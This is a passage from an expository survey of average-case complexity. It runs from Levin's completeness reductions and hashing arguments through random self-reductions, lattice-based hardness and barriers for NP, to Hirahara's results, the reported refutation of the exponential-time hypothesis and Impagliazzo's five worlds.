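- if D(x) > 2⁻ⁿ, then C(x) is a 1 followed by z, where z contains the digits that the binary expansions of F(x⁻) and F(x) share before they first differ.

The following table shows this for a skewed distribution on three-bit strings. The last column gives each codeword's probability among all strings of its length.

| x | D(x) | F(x) in binary | C(x) | 2^(−length of C(x)) |
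|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/32 | 0.00001 | 0000 | 1/16 |
| 001 | 1/32 | 0.00010 | 0001 | 1/16 |
| 010 | 1/2 | 0.10010 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 011 | 1/32 | 0.10011 | 0011 | 1/16 |
| 100 | 1/32 | 0.10100 | 0100 | 1/16 |
| 101 | 1/4 | 0.11100 | 11 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 3/32 | 0.11111 | 0110 | 1/16 |
| 111 | 1/32 | 1.00000 | 0111 | 1/16 |

Only 010 and 101 have probability above 1/8. For 010, the expansions 0.00010 and 0.10010 differ in their first digit, so z is empty and the codeword is 1. For 101, the expansions 0.10100 and 0.11100 both begin with 1 and then differ, so z = 1 and the codeword is 11. To decode 11, we drop the leading 1 to recover z, then append a 1 to z to get the binary number 0.11, or 3/4. This lies between F(100) = 5/8 and F(101) = 7/8, so the string is 101.

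In general, two numbers that share their first |z| binary digits differ by at most 2^(−|z|), so |z| is at most log₂(1/D(x)). The codeword is one bit longer, which gives 2^(−|C(x)|) ≥ D(x)/2 for every x. If the last string in the order is likely, its codeword needs a small adjustment. Computing C(x) takes polynomial time because the ensemble is computable.

The new reduction maps x to (M′, C(x), 1ᵗ). M′ guesses a string and a proof, checks that the string's codeword is C(x), and checks the proof. No two strings of the same length share a codeword, so M′ accepts exactly when x is a yes-instance. The full reduction also includes the length n next to the codeword, which adds O(log n) bits and so lowers the probability by only a polynomial factor. The probability of the triple is therefore at least 2^(−|M′|)·D(x) divided by a polynomial. M′ depends on the problem and the ensemble but not on x,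 so 2^(−|M′|) is a constant and domination holds.

This constant makes the theorem much weaker for instances of practical size than it is asymptotically. If the description of M′ takes 1,000 bits, achieving a failure rate of δ on the original problem requires a failure rate below 2^(−1000)·δ on bounded halting. A heuristic scheme's running time is polynomial in the inverse of the failure rate, so the bound on the running time contains an enormous constant factor.

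### Levin's tiling problem

Bounded halting can encode every other problem in NP, perhaps unsurprisingly, since it refers explicitly to machines. Levin's complete problem is about tiles. A tile is a square with a letter at each corner, and two adjacent tiles match if the letters at their shared corners agree. An instance gives a set of permitted tiles, a number n and a row of fewer than n matching tiles. The problem is to extend the row to an n-by-n square of matching permitted tiles. In a random instance, the row is built from left to right, with each tile chosen uniformly from the permitted ones that match the tile before it.

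Gurevich observed in *Complete and Incomplete Randomized NP Problems* that Levin's proof splits into two parts, a proof that bounded halting is complete and a reduction from bounded halting to tiling. In the second part, the tiled square represents the history of a computation, with the machine's tape along one axis and time along the other. The permitted tiles enforce the machine's rules, the given row contains its input, and the tiles the solver chooses represent the machine's guesses. The compressed input is close to uniformly random, so the given row is close to a typical random row.

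### From computable to samplable ensembles

The encoding requires F, and for many samplable ensembles nobody knows how to compute it. It therefore remained possible that every NP problem is easy under simple distributions while some efficient sampler still generates hard instances. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) ruled this out in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly*, proving that if every NP problem has an efficient randomized heuristic under the uniform distribution, then every NP problem has one under every samplable ensemble. Trained networks come from such an ensemble, so the theorem applies to NP questions about them, such as whether some input makes a network's output exceed a threshold.

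A sampler S turns a string r of m coin flips into an instance S(r). A solver receives only x = S(r), and recovering r from x may be difficult. Knowing r can also make the problem easier, since a sampler might choose a solution first and build the instance around it. Impagliazzo and Levin, paraphrasing earlier work, compare this to the difference between generating problems that are hard for someone else and problems that are hard for oneself. Both facts are obstacles to an obvious way of proving the theorem, which is to study the problem "given r, is S(r) a yes-instance?" with r uniformly random.

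Their proof replaces the exact encoding with random hashing. The hash function h is chosen at random from a family of functions with short descriptions, such as h(x) = Ax + b for a random matrix A and vector b of bits, with arithmetic modulo 2. For any two different inputs, the outputs are uniformly random and independent of each other.

Suppose first that S produces each of 2^k strings with equal probability. The reduction picks a random h with k-bit outputs and maps x to the pair (h, h(x)). The new problem is to find coin flips r and a proof w that S(r) is a yes-instance, where h(S(r)) must equal the given value. The hash value has to be about k bits long. If it is much shorter, many strings share the hash value of x, and the solver may return a proof about one of the others. If it is much longer, the pairs that the reduction produces are a tiny fraction of all pairs, so domination fails.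 At k bits, x has a constant probability of being the only string S can produce with that hash value, and the pairs are still close to uniform.

When the probabilities vary, the hash value of x should be about ℓ = log₂(1/D(x)) bits long. The reduction may be unable to compute ℓ, so it guesses a value at random from 0 to m and is right with probability 1/(m + 1). There may also be far more than 2^ℓ strings less likely than x, and many of them could share its hash value. The reduction excludes most of these by applying a second hash function to the coin flips and requiring its output to be a particular string of m − ℓ bits.

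For example, if the sampler flips 100 coins and 2⁶⁰ of the outcomes produce x, then D(x) = 2⁻⁴⁰ and ℓ = 40. The second hash function has 60-bit outputs, so about 2⁴⁰ of all outcomes meet the requirement, including about one that produces x. The first hash function's 40 bits are enough to separate x from the others with constant probability.

A guess of ℓ is usually wrong, but the reduction can check any r and w the solver returns by testing whether S(r) = x and whether w is a valid proof for x. It repeats the process polynomially many times and answers "no" if it never finds a valid proof.

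These tests require a solver that finds proofs, while DistNP consists of decision problems. In the worst-case setting, we can find a proof one bit at a time by using a decision algorithm to check whether some proof begins with a given prefix. A heuristic might fail on exactly the prefixes close to a real proof. These are rare among all prefixes, but every such search must reach them. Shai Ben-David, Benny Chor, Goldreich and Michael Luby avoided this problem by using a separate query for each bit of the proof. This works if there is only one proof, and if there are several, a random hash condition of suitable length leaves exactly one with constant probability.

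The hashing proof gives only error-prone heuristics, because failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a second proof, also by Impagliazzo and Levin, that covers errorless heuristics too. If NP is easy under the uniform distribution, then one-way functions do not exist, so an efficient algorithm can recover nearly uniform coin flips r with S(r) = x for most x. The assumed heuristic then solves the problem "is S(r) a yes-instance?", because r is nearly uniform. The obvious approach therefore works, but only because the assumption makes samplers invertible.

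### Why natural problems are missing

*All Natural NPC Problems Have Average-Case Complete Versions* (Livne, 2006) gives a condition under which an NP-complete problem has a DistNP-complete version, and all known NP-complete problems appear to meet it. Goldreich states the result for a standard list of 21 problems, including satisfiability. The proof takes a reduction f from bounded halting that preserves alphabetical order, and uses the distribution of its outputs f(x) on instances x. Because f preserves order, the cumulative probability of f(x) equals that of x, so the new distribution is computable. But it concentrates on formulas that encode machine computations, which Goldreich takes as a reason to doubt that computable distributions correspond to natural ones.

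It is difficult to combine a natural problem with a natural distribution. Random 3-SAT shows how strict the domination condition is. With 1,000 variables there are about 1.3 billion possible clauses, so a formula with 4,000 random clauses contains about 121,000 random bits, and any particular formula has a probability of about 2^(−121,000). A deterministic reduction to this distribution must therefore start from instances that are about as unlikely, so each must contain nearly 121,000 random bits.

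Standard reductions start from far fewer random bits than a random 3-SAT formula contains. The reduction from circuits to formulas, for example, adds no randomness. A randomized reduction could supply the missing bits by adding random clauses, but those clauses would have to leave the answer unchanged. Nobody has found a way to do this for random 3-SAT.

Levin and Venkatesan obtained a similar result for a graph problem. Given a random directed graph, the task is to colour some edges with three colours and leave a specified number blank, so that every three-node pattern in the result is on a given list. The reduction uses gadgets built from structures that random graphs tend to contain. One is a set of about log₂ n nodes whose edges arrange them in a single order. A random graph contains about one such set on average, so planting one distorts the distribution very little.

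The drawback is that the problem includes an artificial feature, a list of patterns, which is also random. There are up to 5⁹, or 1,953,125, possible patterns, so the chance of drawing the particular list that a reduction needs may be as low as 2^(−1,953,125). This probability does not depend on n, so the reduction can still meet the domination condition. Levin and Venkatesan state that their result has no direct bearing on classical problems such as finding cliques in random graphs.

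Bogdanov and Trevisan compare this situation to the study of approximation before the PCP theorem, which in the 1990s gave researchers a general method for proving that approximate solutions are hard to find. When they revised their survey in 2021, they kept both the comparison and their remark that no hardness result supports the belief that random satisfiability problems are hard at certain clause densities.

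Completeness would make random 3-SAT hard on average if any problem in DistNP is. Without it, random 3-SAT could be easy even if bounded halting is hard on average, and a fast algorithm for random 3-SAT would not be known to help with any other problem in the class. Researchers who rely on the hardness of a natural distributional problem must therefore assume that hardness separately or derive it another way.

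## When worst-case hardness carries over to typical instances

For some problems, worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness, because any algorithm that solves most random instances can be turned into one that solves every instance. The simplest proof of this kind is for the permanent, and others are for lattice problems, on which much recent cryptography depends. Nobody has found such a proof for an NP-complete problem, and two theorems make it unlikely that the standard methods will produce one.

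### Random self-reduction for the permanent

The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the sum, over all ways to match each row with a different column, of the product of the matched entries. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Richard Lipton observed around 1990 that an algorithm that computes the permanent modulo a prime for most matrices can be used to compute it for all of them.

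Take the prime 7 and let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. Suppose we do not know this and have only an algorithm that is reliable on random matrices. We draw a random matrix B, say with rows (2, 5) and (1, 3), and run the algorithm on A + tB for t = 1, 2 and 3.

| t | Rows of A + tB, modulo 7 | Permanent, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0), (4, 0) | 0 |
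| 2 | (5, 5), (5, 3) | 5 |
| 3 | (0, 3), (6, 6) | 4 |

Each entry of A + tB is a linear function of t, and the permanent adds up products of two entries. It is therefore a polynomial f(t) of degree at most 2, which three values determine. The interpolation formula is

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 0 − 15 + 4 = −11,

which is 3 modulo 7. Since f(0) is the permanent of A, we have recovered the right answer without running the algorithm on A.

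The method works because each matrix in the table, taken by itself, is uniformly random. For any fixed nonzero t, tB is uniformly random, and adding A keeps it so. The algorithm therefore fails on A + 2B with the same probability as on a uniformly random matrix, however unusual A may be.

For an n-by-n matrix, f has degree at most n, so the reduction needs n + 1 values of t and a prime p of at least n + 2. If the algorithm errs on a δ fraction of matrices modulo p, then all n + 1 answers are right with probability at least

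1 − (n + 1)δ.

This bound holds even though the queries depend on one another. When δ is at most 1/(3(n + 1)), the result is right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the procedure with new matrices B and taking the majority result makes the probability of error exponentially small. For n = 100, the algorithm may err on about one matrix in 303.

To count the perfect matchings in a bipartite graph, we need the permanent of its n × n matrix of zeros and ones, not just its remainder modulo a prime. The permanent of such a matrix is at most n!, so its remainders modulo several primes determine it once the product of the primes exceeds n!. The primes up to a few times n log n are enough. An efficient heuristic for random matrices modulo these primes, even one that sometimes errs, would therefore let us solve every problem in #P efficiently.

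Later work raised the error rate that the reduction can tolerate by querying the algorithm at more points than interpolation needs. In the example, t = 1, …, 6 gives the permanents 0, 5, 4, 4, 5, 0. Suppose the algorithm wrongly returns 1 for t = 2. The correct polynomial still matches five of the six answers. No other polynomial of degree at most 2 does, because two that did would agree with each other in at least four places, and distinct ones agree in at most two. Decoding algorithms for error-correcting codes find the correct polynomial efficiently.

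With enough values of t, decoding handles any error rate below 1/4. Peter Gemmell and Madhu Sudan replaced the line A + tB with a random curve and reached error rates just below 1/2. In 1999 Jin-Yi Cai, Aduri Pavan and D. Sivakumar proved that an algorithm needs to be right on only a 1/q(n) fraction of matrices, for any fixed polynomial q. The prime p must be large enough, since an algorithm that always returns 0 is right on about a 1/p fraction. So unless #P problems have efficient randomized algorithms, every efficient algorithm is wrong on nearly all random matrices modulo a suitable prime. These results concern exact values, and estimating the permanent of a random matrix to within a small relative error may be far easier.

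### VP ≠ VNP on most of a grid

Lipton's reduction shows that random permanents are hard if #P is hard, which nobody has proved. Since November 2026 there has been an unconditional result for a restricted kind of computation. An algebraic circuit starts from the matrix entries and constants, and combines them using only addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that polynomial-size algebraic circuits compute. A family in VNP has the form

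f(x) = Σ g(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}^m,

where g is in VP and m is polynomial in n. The sum has exponentially many terms, much as a counting problem asks about exponentially many possible solutions.

Valiant proved that the permanent is a hardest family in VNP over the real numbers, and conjectured in 1979 that it is not in VP. The November proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the conjecture, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof checker Lean verified both. Computational Complexity reports that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. This bound, equal to n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), eventually exceeds every polynomial but is far below 2ⁿ. The proof handles one of two cases by comparing ranks and the other by diagonalization, which builds a function that differs from each small circuit in turn.

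As stated, the theorem is about the worst case, because a circuit that computes the permanent must be right on every matrix. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends it to most matrices. Let S be a finite set of numbers. The lemma states that a nonzero polynomial of degree D is zero on at most a D/|S| fraction of the grid of points whose coordinates all lie in S, however many variables it has.

Suppose a circuit below the size bound computes a polynomial g of degree at most D, where D ≥ n, and g equals the permanent on more than a D/|S| fraction of the grid. The difference between g and the permanent also has degree at most D, and it is zero on more of the grid than a nonzero polynomial of that degree can be. So g equals the permanent everywhere, which contradicts the lower bound. For example, if the circuit's polynomial has degree at most n² and the matrix entries range over the integers from 1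 to 100n², then the circuit is wrong on at least 99% of the matrices.

The bound on the degree is necessary for a grid of this size. A circuit can produce a polynomial of degree 2^s with s multiplications by squaring repeatedly, and the argument then requires more than 2^s possible values for each entry. A more serious limitation is that algebraic circuits, unlike ordinary programs, can't inspect the digits of a number or branch on a comparison. The theorem therefore doesn't show that random permanents are hard for ordinary programs. Lipton's reduction applies to all efficient programs, but it depends on the assumption about #P.

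### Lattice problems

Permanents are unsuitable for cryptography because it needs solutions that are easy to check, and nobody knows how to check a claimed permanent quickly. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found the first suitable problem whose random instances are provably as hard as the worst instances of a well-studied problem.

A lattice is the set of all sums z₁b₁ + … + zₙbₙ, where b₁, …, bₙ are linearly independent vectors, called a basis, and the zᵢ are integers. The worst-case problem is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, given a basis whose vectors may be very long. All known algorithms that guarantee an estimate within a polynomial factor of the true length take exponential time.

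An instance of Ajtai's average-case problem consists of m random vectors a₁, …, aₘ, each a list of n integers modulo q. The task is to find small integers zᵢ, not all zero, such that z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ is zero modulo q. If 2^m exceeds qⁿ, two different subsets of the vectors have the same sum modulo q, and subtracting one sum from the other gives a solution with every zᵢ equal to −1, 0 or 1. Ajtai proved that an efficient algorithm that solves a noticeable fraction of random instances would yield an efficient randomized algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every n-dimensional lattice to within a polynomial factor. Daniele Micciancio and Oded Regev later reduced the factor to about n.

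The reduction turns an arbitrary lattice into random instances by adding noise:

- It draws short random vectors y₁, …, yₘ. Copies of one cell, the parallelepiped that the basis spans, tile the space, and the reduction records where each yᵢ lies within its cell.
- It divides the cell into qⁿ equal parts and lets aᵢ be the coordinates of the part that contains yᵢ. If the noise is wide enough compared with the spacing of the lattice, aᵢ is almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice.
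- It runs the average-case algorithm on a₁, …, aₘ and obtains z₁, …, zₘ.
- It computes the sum of zᵢ(yᵢ − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the error from rounding yᵢ to a corner of its part. Because the sum of the zᵢaᵢ is zero modulo q, this vector belongs to the lattice. It is short because the zᵢ, the yᵢ and the eᵢ are all small.

The reduction replaces a longer vector with the new one and repeats this until the vectors stop getting shorter. It can estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector from a set of short independent vectors, using known relations between a lattice and its dual.

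Regev introduced a second average-case problem, learning with errors, in 2005. The solver must find a secret list s of n integers modulo q from many pairs (a, b), where a is uniformly random and b = a·s + e modulo q for a small random error e. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s from about n pairs. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice to within a polynomial factor. Chris Peikert and others later replaced the quantum step with a classical one, with somewhat weaker parameters.

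Learning with errors also has a random self-reduction. Let q = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (2, 7). Then a·s = 41, which is 7 modulo 17, and an error of 1 gives b = 8. To randomize the secret, we choose a random list t, say (4, 1), and add a·t = 15 to b, which gives 6 modulo 17. The pair (a, 6) is a correct sample for the secret s + t = (7, 6), with the same error. An algorithm that works for random secrets therefore works for every secret, since we can subtract t from its answer. Cryptographers have built encryption standards on such problems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a quantum attack published in November weakened the mathematics behind two standards only slightly.

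These theorems base cryptography on the assumption that particular lattice problems are hard in the worst case, which could be false even if P ≠ NP. Dorit Aharonov and Regev proved that deciding whether the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is below a given bound or more than about √n times that bound is in both NP and coNP. This problem is therefore not NP-complete unless NP = coNP, and the factors in the reductions are even larger than √n.

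### From mild to extreme hardness

A proof of average-case hardness may show only that every efficient algorithm errs on at least 1% of instances, but cryptography needs problems on which no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing. Yao's XOR lemma shows how to build such problems by combining many instances into one, whose answer is the XOR of the original answers. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so a single unpredictable bit makes the result unpredictable.

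Suppose every circuit of size S errs on at least a δ fraction of the n-bit inputs to a yes-or-no function f. Then for any ε above 2(1 − δ)^k, no circuit of size about ε²S/n can predict the XOR of f's values on k independent random inputs with probability greater than 1/2 + ε. With δ = 1% and k = 1,000, 2(1 − δ)^k is about 0.00009, so ε can be 0.0001, and circuits of that size are right at most 50.01% of the time.

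Russell Impagliazzo's proof shows where (1 − δ)^k comes from. He proved that some set containing at least a δ fraction of the inputs is so hard that small circuits can barely do better than random guessing on it. If any of the k inputs is in this set, the XOR is almost unpredictable. The probability that none of them is in the set is at most (1 − δ)^k. For a smaller advantage ε, the lemma's bound holds only for much smaller circuits.

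The lemma has a drawback for NP problems, since their XOR may fall outside NP. To prove that exactly one of two formulas is satisfiable, one must show that the other is unsatisfiable, and nobody knows short proofs for that. Ryan O'Donnell solved this in 2002 by replacing XOR with functions whose output can change only from "no" to "yes" when more of their inputs become "yes". Proofs for the yes-instances are then enough to prove a "yes" answer to the combined problem. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that his argument makes nearly all degrees of average-case hardness in NP equivalent, from an error rate of 1/p(n), for a polynomial p, up to about 1/2 − 1/n^0.33.

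This leaves the step from the worst case, where an algorithm might fail on only one input of each length, to an error rate of 1/p(n). For problems solvable in exponential time, researchers can take that step by extending a function to a low-degree polynomial and interpolating as for the permanent. Evaluating the polynomial may require all 2ⁿ values of the original function, which an exponential-time algorithm can compute. The same extension would probably take an NP problem outside NP.

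### Why NP-complete problems resist

A reduction from the worst case to the average case is black-box if it uses a heuristic only by querying it, and works with any function that is right often enough, even an uncomputable one. It is non-adaptive if it chooses all its queries before seeing any answers. Lipton's reduction has both properties.

Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved in the early 1990s that if any NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, then the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, collapses to its third level. Few theorists expect the hierarchy to collapse. The theorem assumes that the distribution of each query depends only on the length of the instance, as it does for the permanent.

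The proof turns such a reduction into a way to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. A verifier runs the reduction on the formula a million times, with new coin flips each time, and sends all the queries, say ten per run, to a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The prover must identify the yes-instances and supply a proof for each. It can't pass off a no-instance as a yes-instance, because no valid proof exists, but it could hide a yes-instance by withholding the proof.

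The verifier limits this by counting. For each query position, it stores the probability that a query there is a yes-instance, which is the same for every formula of a given length. If this probability is 30%, the million queries in that position should contain about 300,000 yes-instances, with a standard deviation of about 460. The verifier requires at least 298,000 proofs. The true number of yes-instances is almost certainly below 302,000, so the prover can hide at most 4,000 in each position, or 40,000 in all. At least 96% of the runs then have only correct answers, and the majority result is right.

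Unsatisfiable formulas would thus have short interactive proofs that use a little stored information for each input length. Standard results would convert these into ordinary short proofs that use more stored information, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This argument does not rule out Lipton's reduction, because the verifier cannot check a claimed permanent.

In 2003, Bogdanov and Trevisan removed the condition on the query distribution. They proved that if there is a non-adaptive black-box reduction from an NP-complete problem to some problem in NP with a samplable ensemble, the hierarchy again collapses to its third level. The query distribution may now depend on the formula, so the expected number of yes-instances is no longer available to the verifier.

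Their solution separates out any instances that the reduction queries far more often than they appear under the ensemble D. These instances have a small total probability under D, so a heuristic could answer "no" to all of them and still meet its guarantee. Because the reduction must work with every such heuristic, the verifier can treat their answers as "no" without asking for proofs. This step relies on the black-box property, since a reduction tailored to one heuristic might not work with the changed answers. The ensemble dominates the remaining queries, in the sense of Levin's reductions, so the verifier can check the prover's answers to them against statistics about D.

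Even with these theorems, P ≠ NP may imply that NP is hard on average, and this may be provable. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that a proof could still use adaptive reductions, which choose later queries based on earlier answers, or reductions that use the heuristic's code. Adi Akavia and colleagues proved related limits on basing one-way functions on NP-hardness, including one that covers adaptive reductions for a restricted class of functions.

 

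### Reductions that use the heuristic's code

In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara gave the first reduction of this kind from a problem that is probably not in coNP. Black-box methods apparently cannot give such a reduction. The problem is to decide whether Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x within t steps, is at most a given number. It is in NP because the program itself is a short proof. Hirahara proved that if this problem has an efficient errorless heuristic for random strings, then an efficient randomized algorithm can estimate Kᵗ(x) for every string x.

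Suppose the heuristic decides whether a string u has a program at least five bits shorter than u. Fewer than 1/16 of all strings have such a program, since there are too few short programs. If the heuristic answers "don't know" on at most another 1/16, it answers "no" on at least 7/8 of random strings. Because it is errorless, it never answers "no" on a compressible string.

To estimate Kᵗ(x), the reduction builds longer strings from x. In a simple version from Hirahara's later work, it draws k random strings, uses each to compute one parity bit of x, and appends these k bits to the random strings. If x has a fast program much shorter than k bits, that program can replace the k parity bits, so every string built this way is compressible and the heuristic never outputs "no".

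Now suppose that the heuristic almost never answers "no" on the constructed strings. Because it behaves differently on truly random strings, a reconstruction procedure can use the difference to recover x from about k bits. Those bits, the procedure and the heuristic's code together form a program for x of length about k, with a polynomially longer running time. The reduction can estimate how far x can be compressed by trying different values of k and checking for "no" answers. In the 2018 theorem, the estimate could be off by roughly the square root of the true length.

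The program for x must contain the heuristic's code, which has constant length because the heuristic is an efficient algorithm. An arbitrary function that answers queries has no such code, so the argument is not black-box and Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Nobody knows whether estimating Kᵗ(x) in this sense is NP-hard. If it is, the worst-case hardness of NP would imply that some NP problems have no efficient errorless heuristics. Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard when some bits of x are unspecified, but his reduction to the average case does not cover that version.

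### Average-case hardness from exponential worst-case hardness

In 2021, Hirahara proved a more general result from a stronger assumption. Let UP be the class of NP problems in which every yes-instance has exactly one proof. He showed that if some problem in UP has no algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n/log n)), where n is the input length in bits, then some problem in DistNP has no errorless heuristic scheme.

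The conclusion is weaker for NP as a whole. If some NP problem has no algorithm with that running time, then some problem in DistNP has no average-polynomial-time algorithm whose running time on each input can be bounded in advance by a polynomial-time calculation. That DistNP problem could still have an algorithm that is fast on average but whose running time can't be bounded this way.

The n/log n comes from a counting argument about compression. Assume that every problem in DistNP has an errorless heuristic scheme, and let x be a yes-instance of a UP problem. Hirahara showed that, for any time bound t, the unique proof has a description, given x, whose length is about

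Kᵗ(x) − K^(t^c)(x)

for some constant c. This is the number of bits that a program for x can save if its time limit rises from t to t^c. Trying all descriptions of that length finds the proof, so x is easy if the saving is small for some t that isn't too large.

Such a t always exists. The time limits n, n^c, n^(c²) and so on, up to 2^(n/log n), number log n up to a constant factor. The savings between consecutive limits add up to at most about n bits, because x already has a program of that length at the first limit. At least one saving is therefore O(n/log n). For example, if n = 2²⁰ and c = 2, eleven consecutive savings fit below the limit and total at most about a million bits, so the smallest is at most about 95,000 bits. The search then takes roughly 2^95,000 steps, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying every proof of a million bits.

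### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

Hirahara's assumption resembles the exponential-time hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis in October 2026 might seem to threaten it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that, for formulas with n variables, the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is n·log log n/√(log n) up to a constant factor. Anthropic independently found its own algorithm. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model discovered the core of it on 16 October without human input. Anthropic's algorithm is deterministic, counts satisfying assignments, and has a formal proof in Lean.

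The result has no practical effect on satisfiability solving. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

The new algorithm also leaves Hirahara's assumption intact. The exponential-time hypothesis measures time by the number of variables, whereas Hirahara's assumption measures it by the number of bits in the input. Naming one of v variables takes about log₂ v bits, so a formula with v variables and O(v) clauses has a length N of v log v bits, up to a constant factor. Then v is O(N/log N), and trying all 2^v assignments takes 2^(O(N/log N)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. For example, a formula with a million variables and four million clauses takes about 252 million bits, which makes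 N/log₂ N about nine million, well above the number of variables. Formulas with more clauses per variable are longer still, so trying every assignment already solved 3-SAT within Hirahara's bound before the new algorithm.

The same is true of many familiar NP-complete problems. A graph with v vertices takes about v²/2 bits to describe, and an exhaustive search for a large clique takes about 2^v steps. A problem that violates the bound must have proofs almost as long as its instances and no way to find them faster than exhaustive search. One candidate is the problem of deciding whether an n-bit string y equals f(w) for some n-bit string w, where f is a fixed function that is easy to compute and seems hard to invert.

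A reduction from this problem to 3-SAT introduces variables for the steps in computing f. If computing f takes n² steps, the formula has at least about n² variables, and the new algorithm is slower than trying all 2ⁿ strings w. Even if computing f takes only linear time, the known consequence is not strong enough. Computational Complexity gives Bernardo Subercaseaux's bound for simulating T steps of a nondeterministic machine, which has an exponent of about T(log log T)³/√(log T). When T = n, this exponent is still larger than n/log n. Fortnow adds that a comparable speed-up for every NP problem would require a far faster 3-SAT algorithm, one whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

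The refutation does affect a related theorem. In 2022 Lijie Chen, Hirahara and Neekon Vafa adapted the 2021 method to problems that a nondeterministic machine solves in linear time. Assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, they showed that for some ε > 0, some of these problems have no algorithm that runs in time n^(1+ε) on average and whose running time can be estimated equally fast. That assumption has been refuted, so the theorem no longer supports its conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true. They also proved a version for UP, assuming that some problem in that class needs more than 2^(√n) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The new satisfiability algorithms do not contradict this second assumption.

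## Problems believed hard on average

Nobody has derived the average-case hardness of NP from P ≠ NP, so researchers assume that particular distributional problems are hard. These assumptions differ in strength. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, one for each way the main open questions could turn out, and complexity theorists still use his names for them.

### Five possible worlds

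| World | NP in the worst case | NP on average | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | easy | none | impossible |
| Heuristica | hard | easy | none | impossible |
| Pessiland | hard | hard | none | impossible |
| Minicrypt | hard | hard | exist | impossible |
| Cryptomania | hard | hard | exist | possible |

Public-key cryptography requires one-way functions, which require NP problems that are hard on average, which require NP problems that are hard in the worst case. Nobody has proved any of the converse implications.

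Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a teacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class afterwards. In Algorithmica Grouse can't do this, because anyone who can check a solution efficiently can also find one. Computers there design optimal circuits and find proofs in roughly the time it takes to write them down. No code is secure, and people can identify one another remotely only by physical means.

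Hard instances exist in Heuristica, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss a day to solve. Life in Heuristica could still differ from life in Algorithmica, because the time needed to solve a problem may depend on the time spent posing it. Suppose that solving takes twice as long as posing, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem took time T to pose, it is solved at time 3T, the next at 9T, and the tenth at about 59,000T.

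Algorithmica and Heuristica also differ in circuit design. In Algorithmica, we can build an algorithm that checks whether a circuit computes a given function, and then use it to search for the smallest such circuit. In Heuristica, the checking algorithm works on most circuits but may fail on the smallest ones, because they are very unusual.

Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of his five worlds. Grouse can easily generate problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Many practical problems have no good algorithms, and cryptography is impossible. The few benefits come from the absence of one-way functions. For example, an efficient algorithm can learn to predict an unknown program's behaviour from examples of its inputs and outputs, provided the inputs come from a samplable distribution.

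In Minicrypt Grouse finally wins, because he can generate hard problems together with their answers. People can sign messages, and two people who already share a short secret can communicate privately. People can't agree on a secret over a public channel, which is possible only in Cryptomania. There Grouse can tell all the other pupils the answer by talking with them openly in class, without Gauss learning it from what he hears.

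Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania closest to the real world, but called its foundations fragile. The main public-key systems of the time depended on factoring or discrete logarithms, which quantum computers could solve efficiently. Learning with errors has since provided an alternative. None of the five worlds has been ruled out, even with the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson describes that conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Even a proof that NP has no efficient randomized algorithms would exclude only Algorithmica.

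### One-way functions and solved instances

A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it and no efficient randomized algorithm A inverts it with more than negligible probability. Formally, for every such A and every polynomial q,

Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/q(n)

for all large n, where x is a uniformly random n-bit string. A does not have to recover x itself, since any input with the same output counts. Multiplying two large primes is the traditional candidate.

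Average-case hardness alone does not give a one-way function. In Pessiland, a sampler can turn coin flips r into a hard instance S(r). An efficient algorithm can recover suitable coin flips from the instance, but the coin flips do not reveal a solution.

Suppose an efficient sampler G turns random coin flips r into an instance together with its solution, and almost every instance is hard for anyone who has not seen r. Then the function that maps r to the instance alone is one-way. An algorithm that inverted it would find coin flips that produce the same instance, and running G on them would also produce a solution. Conversely, anyone with a one-way function f can generate hard instances with known solutions by drawing a random x, publishing f(x) and keeping x secret.

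Planting a solution in an instance can easily make it much simpler to solve. Suppose we choose a secret assignment to 10,000 variables, draw random three-variable clauses, and discard those that the assignment makes false. For any three variables, seven of the eight sign patterns survive, and 12 of their 21 literals are true, so each literal agrees with the assignment with probability 4/7. If every variable occurs in 2,000 clauses, setting each one according to its more common sign almost certainly recovers the whole assignment.

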